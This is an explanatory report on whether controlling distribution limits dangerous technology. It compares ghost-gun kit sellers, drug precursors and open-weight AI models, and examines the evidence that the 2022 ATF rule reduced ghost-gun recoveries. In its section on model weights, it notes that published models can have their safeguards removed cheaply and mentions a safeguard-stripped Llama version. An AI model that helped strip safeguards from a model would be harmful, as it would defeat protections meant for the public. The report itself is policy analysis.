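# Does controlling distribution work against dangerous technology? Ghost guns, restricted software and AI model weights

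## What does it mean to control a technology through its distribution?

Distribution control means trying to limit a dangerous thing by restricting who may sell, publish, host or ship it. Governments have tried it on guns, drugs, explosives, encryption software and pirated films. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, studied whether to extend it to the files that make up AI models. Its appeal is mostly practical, because a licensing office can inspect gun dealers far more easily than the police can watch everyone who might want a gun.

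A rule on sellers protects the public only if people have to go through those sellers to get the technology. Someone who prints a pistol frame at home, or finishes one from a kit that an unlicensed seller shipped, ends up with a working gun without meeting a dealer who would check the buyer and record the sale. The result is a ghost gun, a firearm without a serial number, which US agencies call a privately made firearm. Someone who copies the frame's design file from a friend bypasses the kit seller as well.

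### Rules on making, distributing, possessing and using

A law can restrict the making, distribution, possession or use of a technology, and the authorities have a different job in each case.

American gun law contains an example of a rule on distribution. In the U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts* section, Congress allows only licence holders to engage in the business of importing, manufacturing or dealing in firearms. The clause does not cover a person who makes one pistol for private use, because that person is not engaged in the business.

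Congress also forbids convicted felons to possess a gun, wherever it came from. *Privately Made Firearms*, a January 2025 report by the federal firearms agency ATF, describes a Wisconsin case that shows how such a rule can help prosecutors. Investigators had evidence that a convicted felon was making guns on 3D printers in a basement and trading them for methamphetamine. He pleaded guilty to two possession charges and was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

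A recent British law on AI includes a rule on making. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives a maximum sentence of five years. The official text marks the section "prospective", meaning that it is not yet in force. A law against armed robbery, by contrast, is a rule on use, because it punishes what somebody did with a gun and does not restrict the gun itself.

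Rules on making and possession apply even to someone working at home, but the authorities have to find that person to enforce them. Rules on use mostly take effect after the harm is done. To enforce rules on distribution, the authorities need only a list of distributors and some way to pressure them, which is why governments so often start there. In practice, governments combine these kinds of rules. According to ATF, at least 17 US states and the District of Columbia regulate some aspect of ghost guns, variously through rules on serial numbers, reporting, possession, manufacture and sale.

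### Control points

A control point is a place in the supply chain where the authorities can enforce a rule on a few identifiable parties. Legal scholars often call these parties gatekeepers. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should hold private parties liable for wrongdoing that they neither commit nor profit from, but could disrupt by refusing to cooperate.

The parties that could control distribution differ from one good to the next. They include the producer, the retailer, the host (a service that stores files and offers them for download), the payment firm, the carrier that moves the parcel, the maker of a tool such as a 3D printer, and the supplier of an input such as a chemical. A long chain offers many places to intervene, but most are poor choices.

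The best demonstration is *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the business behind spam email from the message to the delivered parcel. They collected almost a billion web links from spam over three months, made more than 100 purchases of pills, fake watches and pirated software, and recorded who supplied each service along the way. Then they asked how much of the trade would stop if a given registrar, host or bank withdrew.

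A good target had to be hard for sellers to replace, as well as concentrated in a few companies. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names, but a seller could register a new name elsewhere, since there were about 900 accredited registrars and a name cost under a dollar in bulk. Hosting was even easier to replace, with thousands of providers and prices as low as $30 a month. Banks were harder to replace. Just three handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, and a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. While the researchers went on placing orders for four months, many sellers switched banks, but only one bank appeared that had not been in the original set.

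A control point should therefore be judged by how much money and time the other side would lose in replacing it. Levchenko and colleagues estimated the effect of cutting off the banks but did not observe it, so their result suggests where pressure should work. Banks are also a bottleneck only for things people pay for, which matters for several of the goods discussed later. A gun file or an AI model that its author gives away does not pass through a bank.

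### Four properties that decide how much a control can do

Four properties of a good go a long way towards settling whether it has a usable control point.

The first consideration is how much it takes to make another copy. Making another factory pistol takes steel, machine time and labour, while copying a computer file takes almost nothing. The copied file is also as good as the original, so each person who receives it can become a distributor, and stopping the original publisher may then achieve little.

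The number of suppliers matters because each one has to be licensed, watched or persuaded. The count must include suppliers who would enter the trade if the current ones left, as the case of the spam registrars shows.

A control that would otherwise fail can work if a necessary input is scarce. The recipe for a drug may be widely available, for example, while one of the chemicals is hard to get. A chemical that has lawful uses but is also needed to make a drug or an explosive is called a precursor. How scarce a precursor is depends on whether producers can use substitutes. *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), describes producers continually switching to chemicals that the law does not yet cover.

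Traceability is the last of the four. Police trace a factory gun by following its serial number through the maker's and dealers' records to the first retail buyer. Dealers therefore have a reason to keep honest records, since a gun found at a crime scene can be traced to the shop that sold it. ATF reports that the great majority of ghost guns have no marking that would allow such a trace.

Controls that are hopeless at one stage of a technology may have some effect at the next. The design file for a printed gun, for example, costs nothing to copy, but making and firing the gun still requires a printer, material and ammunition.

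### Open-source software and model weights

Two of the goods in the comparison need more explanation, and both are files.

Programmers write software as source code, text that a person can read and change. Open-source software has source code published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) traces the idea to the free software movement, in which "free" meant liberty, not price. The best-known example is Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the formal definition, does not accept licences that restrict what the software can be used for. An open-source licence in this strict sense therefore cannot include a safety rule on use, such as a ban on using the software for weapons.

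An AI model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which the developer produces by training the model on many examples. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and let customers query the model over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". There are also intermediate arrangements, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, a distribution control that the company imposes on itself.

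NTIA identifies three consequences of publishing a model. Users can alter it for far less money than training one from scratch. The developer can no longer monitor what users do or recall the model, because deleting the file from a host leaves the copies people have already downloaded and can share. And users can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending any data to the developer. Their alterations can include removing safeguards, the training or filters intended to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Nobel and colleagues say a determined person can do this for under $200, and mention a version of Llama, Meta's model family, with all its safeguards removed.

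Companies often call such models open source, but the label is inexact. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 lists forbidden uses and requires firms with more than 700 million monthly users to seek permission, terms that the open-source definition rules out. Meta also withheld the training data, so outsiders could adjust the model but could not rebuild it or take its design in a new direction, as programmers routinely do with open-source code. Nobel and colleagues acknowledge that this partial openness may make misuse somewhat harder than it would be under full openness. But it does little to prevent harm from a model that is already dangerous as published.

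### What it means for a control to work

A distribution control might end the supply of a technology. It might leave the technology available but more expensive or harder to get, which will deter some people and not others, depending on what each stands to gain. It might only delay the spread, which can be worthwhile if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence. Or it might reduce the harm, which is usually the goal but does not follow automatically from any of the other effects.

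The Taliban's ban on drug production in Afghanistan, announced in 2022, shows that a ban can nearly end production in one country without making the drug scarce elsewhere. EUDA cites estimates that poppy cultivation and opium production fell by 95% in 2023 and stayed about as low in 2024. The ban has so far had little effect on Europe's heroin market. Large stockpiles, better processing and adulteration kept the drug available, and the agency thinks a shortage is unlikely in the short to medium term. Many Afghan farmers and "opium cooks" have meanwhile moved across the border to Balochistan in Pakistan, whose output in 2025 may rival Afghanistan's. If it does, the ban will have only interrupted production for a time, and stockpiles will have covered most of the gap. Even a real shortage might not have reduced harm, since one of the fears was that users would turn to synthetic opioids.

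Judging whether a rule worked requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Comparing the years before and after it is rarely enough. EU seizures of chemicals used to make synthetic drugs fell from 178 tonnes in 2023 to 64 tonnes in 2024, and EUDA attributes the drop to new international controls on a range of those chemicals. But 2023 was a peak, and the average over the past decade was about 54 tonnes a year, so seizures would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. A better method would compare the places or products under the rule with similar ones outside it, and check that both groups had followed similar trends before the rule took effect.

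For AI models, the same idea is called marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources, such as search engines, already make possible. NTIA adopted this as its standard but cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

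### Displacement

The Afghan farmers who moved to Pakistan are an example of displacement, a shift to another supplier, product, place or method after the authorities restrict one. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a review by the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), concludes that displacement is the exception in ordinary crime, although people who distrust distribution controls often assume that blocking one route always sends the same quantity by another. Crime would be fully displaced only if offenders committed a fixed amount of it whatever the obstacles and could easily change their place and method. Many shoplifters, for example, are opportunists who give up when the goods carry tags. Prevention can even reduce crime in places that nobody protected, because offenders overestimate its reach.

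This may offer little reassurance about dangerous technology, because most of the evidence concerns burglary, theft and similar crimes in small areas. EUCPN itself warns that organised groups have the money, knowledge and contacts to move their business to another region or country. Cocaine traffickers did much the same after customs and police tightened checks at Europe's main ports, making more use of smaller ports, transfers at sea, semi-submersible vessels and drones, according to EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026). Controls on technology will probably have mixed results, with casual users giving up more readily than committed ones.

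### Why seizure counts are an imperfect measure

Governments most often report what they have seized, because they can count it. A seizure figure is the product of two unknowns, the amount in circulation and the share of it that the authorities find and record. A rise may mean that a control is failing or that the police are trying harder.

US police recovered and traced 1,629 suspected ghost guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. ATF believes that people were making more of them, but also that officers had become better at recognising and reporting them. It also believes that police forces hold many more that they never submitted for tracing. State figures also suggest that trace counts are an imperfect measure of how many ghost guns people make. North Dakota, with fewer than a million people, had 998 traces in 2022 and 2023, more than the District of Columbia. One large haul or one unusually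 diligent agency seems a likelier explanation than a surge in people making guns at home there.

Drug seizures can appear to rise or fall depending on how they are measured. Between 2014 and 2024, the number of herbal cannabis seizures in the EU fell by 34%, while the quantity seized rose by 79%, according to EUDA. In the methods notes to its *Statistical Bulletin 2021* (2021), EUDA's predecessor, the EMCDDA, preferred the number of seizures as a guide to trends because a few large hauls can swing the quantity. It also warned that changes in law and police practice affect both measures.

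Seizure figures are easier to interpret alongside an independent measure of drug use. In 2024, EU countries reported more cocaine seizures but a smaller total quantity. Analysis of city wastewater, which detects what people have consumed, showed use still rising in many places, although the smaller quantity seized might on its own suggest a shrinking trade. EUDA declined to draw a firm conclusion from the seizures, given the extra police and customs activity at the time. Gun files and model weights have no comparable measure, because a host can count only the downloads from its own servers, and the copies people make afterwards leave no common record.

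## How did ghost guns get around the rules on selling firearms?

American law regulates the sale of a gun mainly through one component. From about 2009, companies sold that component almost finished and argued that it was not yet a firearm. Customers could buy it without a background check, and the guns they completed at home had no serial number. The companies left the last step to the customer because federal law lets a private person make a gun for personal use without a licence.

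### How the licensed system works

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, soon after the assassinations of Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), Congress had found that criminals could too easily get largely untraceable guns, often by ordering them by mail to evade state laws on in-person sales. Today the Act places duties on the businesses between the factory and the buyer.

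A company needs a federal licence to make or import guns for sale. It must engrave or cast a serial number on each gun and keep a permanent record of where the gun went. The dealer also needs a licence, and records the gun's arrival and sale. Before handing the gun to a private buyer, the dealer must in most cases run a background check, which should stop felons and other people legally barred from having guns. ATF relies on the company's and dealer's records to trace a gun to its first retail buyer.

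That buyer may have sold the gun years ago or lost it to a thief, so a successful trace does not necessarily identify the criminal. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) mentions a view that serial numbers matter less to tracing than officials suggest. Still, a successful trace gives detectives a lead, and traces of ghost guns rarely succeed. Of the ghost guns that police submitted from 2017 to 2021, the government traced only about 1% to an original purchaser, according to USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019*.

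### The part that counts as the gun

All of these duties apply to "firearms", so their reach depends on how the law defines that word. A 1938 federal law counted "any part or parts" of a weapon as a firearm. The 1968 Act is narrower. It covers a weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers silencers, destructive devices such as bombs, and the frame or receiver of a weapon.

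The frame of a pistol, or the receiver of a rifle, is the main structural piece, to which the firing parts attach. A business that sells bare frames therefore needs a licence and must keep records and check buyers, just as it would if it sold whole guns. The Act puts no such duties on a shop that sells only barrels, triggers or magazines.

Congress had in effect chosen to control guns by regulating one part, the frame. This was reasonable in 1968 because, as ATF later put it, the equipment, materials and designs cost too much for individuals to make guns practically or reliably on their own. Anyone who wanted a frame had to get it from a manufacturer.

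But Congress did not define "frame or receiver". Regulators defined it later that year as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. This suited revolvers and older shotguns better than modern designs, many of which divide those components between two pieces or have no hammer. In *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022), ATF warned that some courts had begun to read the definition strictly, and that if others followed, as many as 90% of the country's firearms might have no regulated frame or receiver. The original definition also left open how complete a frame had to be to count as one, and kit sellers used this gap.

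### Selling the part almost finished

ATF decided product by product whether an unfinished frame counted as a firearm. A manufacturer could submit a sample, and the agency would compare it with a finished firearm of the same type. Justice Thomas noted in his *VanDerStok* dissent that before 2022 ATF looked only at the object and ignored any accompanying tools or instructions. A seller could therefore include tools or instructions that made a frame much easier to finish without changing its legal status.

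The trade called these products "80%" frames and receivers, but ATF says that neither it nor the Act uses any percentage as a legal threshold. The agency regulated such blanks when they were imported but not when an American company made them.

People disputed for years whether the sellers had found a gap in the law or were breaking it. According to NRA-ILA (2020), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, ATF had acknowledged that the unfinished pistol frame sold by Polymer80, a Nevada company, was not a firearm. But the Supreme Court majority said that ATF had for decades treated some unfinished frames as firearms, including some no more complete than Polymer80's. Both accounts may be right, since an agency that rules on one product at a time can easily contradict itself.

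The majority held in 2025 that the Act covers at least some kits and unfinished frames, which supports ATF's view that some sellers had needed licences all along. But ATF had not written a rule on kits until 2022, and by the time of the ruling the industry had had more than a decade to find customers. A district judge struck down the rule in 2026.

An earlier enforcement attempt shows how much the uncertainty helped sellers. In December 2020, federal agents raided Polymer80 over its "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a working pistol. ATF argued that the complete kit could readily be converted into a gun. In Firearms News' *NSSF On Polymer80 ATF Raid*, the industry's trade association observed that ATF did not appear to treat unfinished receivers sold on their own as regulated.

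On that reading, the raid concerned a small part of Polymer80's business. The company had shipped at least 1,490 of the complete kits by October 2020, according to the search warrant cited in New York City's *Letter to ATF re Polymer80*. AmmoLand's *Stamps.com & Authorize.net Rat-Out Polymer80's Customers, ATF Raid Reason* cites a figure from the same warrant of about 51,000 purchases from the company between January 2019 and early June 2020. Complete kits would then have made up roughly 3% of its orders.

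### The kit market

Americans made their own guns long before 1968. In the 1980s and 1990s, though, the work took metalworking skill and equipment that few hobbyists had, and the results were often poor. ATF attributes the later growth to the internet, stronger plastics, and cheaper machine tools and 3D printers. Unfinished rifle receivers began to spread on the West Coast in 2009, and ATF connects the timing to a California law restricting assault weapons. Buyers seem to have switched from a restricted product to an unrestricted one, although the timing alone does not prove it.

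Pistol kits came next, and they were far easier to complete. In an ATF test described by the Supreme Court, someone who had never seen the "Buy Build Shoot" kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes. The kit sold for $590, according to the Nevada Appeal's *Dayton firearms business raided by ATF*.

Buying a kit was also easy. IMPO's *Authorities Raid Ghost Gun Maker* reports that ATF agents ordered kits under assumed names and had them shipped to California, giving only a credit card, phone number and email address. The website asked buyers to tick boxes stating that they were not fugitives or otherwise barred from having a gun. A felon who would fail a dealer's background check could buy a kit by lying.

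Polymer80 came to dominate the trade. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported from federal data that the company had produced more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns recovered at crime scenes from 2017 to 2021. Its share of all ghost guns was probably lower, because a gun printed at home usually has no brand to identify. But in the District of Columbia, 208 of the 250 ghost guns that police recovered between 2017 and May 2020 were Polymer80 products, according to Penrose, a reporter for the Nevada news site Carson Now.

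### How many ghost guns police recovered

Between 2017 and 2023, US police recovered 92,702 suspected ghost guns and reported them to ATF for tracing. The percentage changes below are calculated from the yearly numbers in ATF's January 2025 report.

| Year | Suspected ghost guns recovered and traced | Change on the year before |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – |
| 2018 | 2,648 | +63% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | +124% |
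| 2020 | 8,504 | +44% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | +127% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | +41% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | +1% |

Part of the rise reflects better reporting, and the starting point is uncertain. ATF's 2022 assessment put the 2017 figure at 2,552. In that older series, recoveries grew between seven- and eightfold by 2021, while in the newer one they grew almost twelvefold. The increase is large in both series, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

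The totals also include conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic weapon fire automatically. ATF counts them because federal law classes each one as a machine gun. Police recovered 5,816 of these devices in 2023, twice as many as the year before. Without them, the ghost gun count would have fallen by about 11% in 2023 instead of rising slightly. They also account for about 980 of the 1,015 suspected ghost guns traced from North Dakota over the seven years, an oddly high total for that state.

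Ghost guns remained a small minority of the guns that police traced. Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches, and Silencers* gives totals of 337,903 crime guns traced in 2017 and 515,121 in 2023. Ghost guns made up about 0.5% of the 2017 total and 5.3% of the 2023 total, and averaged 3.1% over the whole period. In 2022 and 2023, Polymer80's 9mm pistols made up 2.0% of traced crime guns, while Glock's made up 11.5%. These figures cover only guns that police submitted for tracing.

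"Crime gun" is also a broad term. About 6% of the ghost guns in ATF's series were linked to a homicide, an attempted homicide or another violent crime. In 2022 and 2023, police filed nearly three-quarters of the ghost guns under headings such as illegal possession or "firearm under investigation". Some of those guns may have been used in earlier shootings, but that is harder to find out without a serial number.

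California had by far the most ghost guns. Police there recovered nearly 11,000 in 2021, almost seven times as many as in 2019, according to The Trace. They made up more than 18% of the state's crime guns that year, up from less than 1% in 2016. National averages therefore understate the problem in the worst-affected places.

Kits seem more likely to have added to California's gun supply than to have merely replaced other guns. Ghost guns accounted for nearly all of the state's increase in recovered crime guns in 2020 and 2021, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers stayed fairly level. If criminals had been switching from ordinary pistols to kits, recoveries of ordinary pistols should have fallen. However, gun violence was rising across the country in those years, and demand for ordinary guns may have risen with it.

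### Who bought the kits, and why?

The manufacturers said they served hobbyists. After the ATF raided Polymer80, a rival seller, 80 Percent Arms, defended its products as a "well-defined and legal method" of building firearms. The Truth About Guns printed the statement in *The ATF Raid on Polymer80 Is the Opening Salvo*. Some customers were indeed hobbyists, and the Supreme Court accepted that home hobbyists enjoy assembling kits.

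Gun-control lawyers thought people bought the kits because they came without paperwork. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center told The Trace that many customers were traffickers supplying the criminal market. The Trace noted that the 2022 rule still allowed people to buy a kit and finish it at home if the kit had a serial number and the buyer passed a background check. Pucino argued that customers who enjoyed building guns should have kept buying kits, but sales dropped sharply.

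The fall in sales is good evidence that the lack of background checks and serial numbers was a large part of the kits' appeal. It is weaker evidence that most buyers were criminals, because some law-abiding gun owners dislike any official record of what they own and would also lose interest in a numbered kit. NRA-ILA spoke for such owners when it objected to ATF's seizure of Polymer80's customer records. Sales would also have fallen because sellers were facing lawsuits and leaving the market.

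Federal case files show that traffickers used kits, but not how typical these cases were. By March 2023, ATF had closed 316 trafficking investigations involving ghost guns that it had opened between 2017 and 2021. According to ATF, 32% of the traffickers whose backgrounds agents recorded were convicted felons and 29% had no known criminal activity. The warrant in the Polymer80 case mentioned a Californian who had spent $22,000 on the company's products within two months, apparently to resell the guns. Recoveries also suggest that kits reached people whom dealers would have had to turn away. Of the recovered ghost guns for which police knew the possessor's age, about 5%, or 3,515 guns, were found with someone under 18.

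But ghost guns were a minor route in the illegal gun trade. Those 316 investigations were 3.3% of ATF's trafficking cases in the period. Many traffickers were already getting guns from licensed shops through straw purchasers, who pass a dealer's check and buy for somebody else. Straw purchasers figured in about 40% of the cases where agents identified how the guns were trafficked.

The argument about demand can't be settled without knowing how many kits were sold and what share ended up in crime. CBS News noted that no data exist on the number of parts sold or of ghost guns in circulation. The closest substitute is a count of 51,000 Polymer80 purchases in about 17 months. Police traced some 14,400 ghost guns from all makers in 2019 and 2020, which would suggest that most of what the company sold had not turned up in a police investigation by then. The comparison is very rough, since one order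 could contain several frames or none, and a gun may take years to turn up. A hobbyist's gun can also reach the criminal market later. Mark Kraft, a retired ATF agent, told The Trace that burglars can steal anything that is widely available.

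## Did regulating kit sellers reduce the use of ghost guns in crime?

Police in California recovered 37% fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2021, and many cities elsewhere have reported declines since 2022. Regulating the kit sellers probably caused a good part of the drop. It is hard to say how much, because a federal rule, new state laws and lawsuits against the largest seller all came within a few years, and gun violence was falling anyway.

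### What the 2022 rule required

ATF's rule, issued in April 2022 and effective that August, treated many kits and unfinished frames as firearms. Their makers therefore took on the existing duties of gun manufacturers. According to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), companies selling these products had to get a licence, mark the products with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers.

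ATF also had to decide when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a frame. Under the rule, an unfinished piece can count once it is "clearly identifiable" as part of a gun and somebody could "readily" complete it. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) lists eight factors for judging "readily", including the time, expertise, equipment and expense required, and ATF may consider others. A fixed percentage would have been easier to follow, but sellers could have designed products to fall just short of it, much as they had with the old definition. Under the flexible test, sellers could not always know in advance whether a product was a firearm, and a judge later struck the rule down partly because of that uncertainty.

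The rule also covers some finished ghost guns. According to ATF, a licensed dealer who takes one into stock must put a serial number on it so that police can trace it from then on.

Making a gun at home remained legal, with or without a kit, and people who print a gun for personal use generally do not have to put a serial number on it.

ATF left a larger gap for rifles. From 2022, it treated an unfinished receiver for an AR-15-type rifle as a firearm only if the seller supplied it with tools or a jig, a template that guides the drilling (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge*). The agency had previously ignored tools altogether, but a customer could still order the receiver from one shop and the jig from another.

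### State laws and lawsuits

The Trace reported that by late 2024, 15 states and the District of Columbia had their own laws requiring serial numbers on gun parts and background checks on their sale. California's went furthest, and its earlier attempts show that a rule on owners can achieve little by itself.

From July 2018, anyone making a gun at home in California had to apply to the state for a serial number, which involved a background check. People who already had an unnumbered gun generally had until January 2019 to apply. According to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024), the state received applications for 7,784 guns by the end of 2023. Police recovered 37,064 ghost guns over the same six years. The low number of applications is unsurprising, since people who bought a kit to avoid leaving a record had no reason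 to apply.

California then passed laws in 2022 and 2023 that generally ban the sale of unfinished frames and receivers and the possession of guns without serial numbers. Most of the new provisions took effect on 30 June 2022, about two months before the federal rule.

Cities and states also sued the sellers. Philadelphia brought one of the most successful cases, against Polymer80 and JSD Supply, two of the biggest kit companies. In April 2024 both companies agreed to stop selling kits in a large region around the city for four years, according to NPR's *'Ghost gun' maker goes dark*. Later that year Polymer80's website disappeared, nobody answered its sales line, and a post that appeared to come from its chief executive said the company was shut down "for now".

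Other people in the trade assumed that regulation and lawsuits had together put Polymer80 out of business. Cody Wilson, whose Texas company Defense Distributed also sells products for making guns at home, called it "a victim of its own success". David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which had represented Philadelphia, suspected that Polymer80 was hoping to survive until the Supreme Court struck down the rule.

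Polymer80 was an unusually good control point because so much of the market depended on it, but stopping its sales did not remove the kits it had already shipped. Court documents cited by the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention indicate that one company sold more than 200,000 kits without serial numbers into the state in about six years. Police there recovered roughly 37,600 ghost guns from all makers between 2013 and 2023. Even if many buyers never finished their kits, most of the guns were probably still in private hands when sales stopped. Pucino therefore told The Trace to expect "a continuous, slow decline".

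### How far recoveries fell

California keeps the best records because state law requires police to report every crime gun they recover. The counts below come from the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Year | Ghost guns recovered | Change on the year before | Guns with serial numbers recovered |
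|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 1,593 | – | 42,822 |
| 2020 | 5,579 | +250% | 44,271 |
| 2021 | 10,969 | +97% | 47,221 |
| 2022 | 10,194 | −7% | 46,752 |
| 2023 | 8,471 | −17% | 46,978 |
| 2024 | 8,345 | −1% | 47,617 |
| 2025 | 6,940 | −17% | 46,288 |

The decline is substantial but has reversed less than half of the earlier rise. Police still recovered more than four times as many ghost guns in 2025 as in 2019.

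Published figures for the fall in California vary. The state's summary gives smaller falls, of 13% in 2025 and 33% since the peak, because it includes antiques and factory guns with their serial numbers removed. The state's figures show a fall of 23% from 2021 to 2023, while Smoking Gun's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Lifesaving ATF Ghost Gun Rule* gives 28% for the same period. Neither the original nor the revised counts support 28%. The article gives the same percentage for the fall in Polymer80 recoveries across 34 US cities in 2023, so the writer may have repeated that number by mistake.

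Many cities outside California also reported declines. The Trace collected the following counts in late 2024, some from police departments and the rest from a brief that 20 cities had filed with the Supreme Court.

| City | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 | −9% |
| Baltimore | 516 | 347 | −33% |
| Washington, D.C. | 500 | 407 | −19% |
| New York | 436 | 400 | −8% |
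| Oakland | 354 | 305 | −14% |
| San Francisco | 224 | 195 | −13% |
| Boston | 104 | 86 | −17% |
| Newark | 64 | 39 | −39% |
| Hartford | 58 | 37 | −36% |
| Pittsburgh | 54 | 21 | −61% |

The Trace reports a 25% fall in Baltimore, but its own counts give 33%, so either the percentage or one of the counts is wrong. Together the ten cities recovered 18% fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2022, but they are not a fair sample of the country. The cities that filed the brief wanted the Court to uphold the rule and had little reason to mention places where recoveries had risen. Several other departments that The Trace approached do not track ghost guns.

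The broadest city data come from the gun-control group Everytown, which gathered recovery records from 52 cities in 27 states. Everytown (2025) found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. Everytown had campaigned and litigated against the company, and it credited those efforts, among others, for the fall. The figure also covers only one brand, and some customers could have switched to another kit maker or to a 3D printer. Recoveries of printed guns were rising quickly from a low base. The fall is therefore good evidence that the pressure hurt Polymer80, but weaker evidence about ghost guns as a whole.

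### Did the rules cause the fall?

The most persuasive evidence comes from California, where recoveries of ghost guns fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers fell by only 2%. Less crime or fewer police searches should have lowered both counts, so something specific to ghost guns must have changed.

The same comparison gives little sign that criminals switched to other guns. If they had replaced each missing ghost gun with a factory-made one, recoveries of guns with serial numbers should have risen by about 4,000 a year. Instead they fell by about 900. Some criminals may still have switched, because gun violence was falling generally and recoveries of these guns might otherwise have fallen further. In Everytown's data, Glock pistols grew from 18% of crime guns in 2019 to 24% five years later, but that period includes the kit boom as well as the decline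 that followed, so the increase doesn't show whether criminals switched.

A change in the law may have made California's fall look smaller than it was. The state counts any illegally possessed gun as a crime gun, so after it banned possession of unnumbered guns, a hobbyist's previously lawful pistol could enter the count. In *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023) noted that some of the earlier surge may likewise have reflected only enforcement of the state's registration rule.

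Counterfeits could bias the figures the other way. Some home-made guns carry a copied logo and a false serial number, and police may record them as factory guns. Stricter rules give traffickers more reason to add false numbers, so more ghost guns may now be recorded this way. But the number of guns recorded as factory-made has barely changed, so the effect must be modest unless the number of real factory guns fell by a similar amount.

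The timing is mixed evidence that the rules worked. California's recoveries had stopped growing a year before either the state ban or the federal rule, with 2,894 ghost guns recovered in the third quarter of 2021 and 2,755 in the second quarter of 2022. The new rules therefore cannot explain why the growth ended. Local ordinances, early lawsuits and the easing of the pandemic surge in violence may have helped. But the largest quarterly drop came just after the rules took effect, between the third and fourth quarters of 2022.

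That drop was surprisingly quick for a restriction on new sales. Ordinary guns usually take years to reach a crime scene. Of the guns recovered in 2025 that California could trace to a dealer, 61% had been sold more than three years earlier, and only about 10% within the previous six months. For a ban on sales to have caused the drop within a few months, kits must have been reaching criminals much faster than factory guns do. This is plausible if traffickers were buying kits to resell, as some of ATF's cases suggest. But nobody can measure the delay for a gun that has no record of sale, and the drop may have had another cause.

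Recoveries of unnumbered handguns in California fell by 42% between 2021 and 2025, from 10,885 to 6,316, while recoveries of unnumbered rifles and other long guns rose slightly, from 2,297 to 2,450. These totals include antiques and guns with removed serial numbers, which no rule on kits would affect. Still, the difference between handguns and long guns is roughly what one would expect if the main cause was pressure on the companies selling pistol kits. ATF's lenient treatment of AR-15 receivers may also have contributed, although California's own law is broader.

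It is much harder to separate the effect of the federal rule from the effects of the measures around it. California's ban came two months earlier and applied to owners as well as sellers. Polymer80 faced lawsuits throughout, and the settlement with Philadelphia came in the middle of the decline. All these measures made it harder to sell kits anonymously, so the evidence can be used to judge the whole campaign against sellers, but not how much each part contributed.

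In 2023, the first full year under the rule, the national total rose by 1%, but it fell by about 11% without the conversion devices that ATF includes. This is weak evidence because it covers only one year and comes from police forces that were still learning to recognise ghost guns, but it does not contradict the evidence from California.

*Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of a representative sample of American adults. Of owners who had acquired their latest home-made gun within the previous two years, 67% said they had undergone a background check for it, compared with 45% of those who had acquired theirs earlier. The share with serial numbers rose from 54% to 69%, but that difference could be due to chance. The prices people paid hardly changed, which suggests that if the rule worked, it did so by removing anonymity rather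 than by making kits expensive.

These percentages come from only 40 recent buyers and 91 earlier ones. The survey also counted any gun that its owner had assembled from parts, including a rifle built on a numbered receiver from a licensed shop. This probably explains why nearly half of the earlier buyers had passed a background check when kit sellers did not require one. And traffickers are unlikely to report their purchases to a polling company.

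Fletcher and colleagues also estimated that Americans owned about 4.9 million unnumbered home-made guns. Police recovered fewer than 2% of that number of suspected ghost guns between 2017 and 2023. The estimate is based on 138 owners, but even if it is much too high, police have probably never encountered most ghost guns, as the rough count of Polymer80's orders also suggested. Theft and resale could therefore supply the illegal market for years after the last anonymous kit is sold.

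No controlled study of the federal rule appears to exist. De Biasi, Braga and colleagues wrote in *Ghost guns and crime* (2024) that very little was known even about what kinds of ghost guns police recover and what crimes they are involved in. In February 2026, Fletcher and colleagues were still calling for studies of the rule's effects, having found their own sample too small to measure them.

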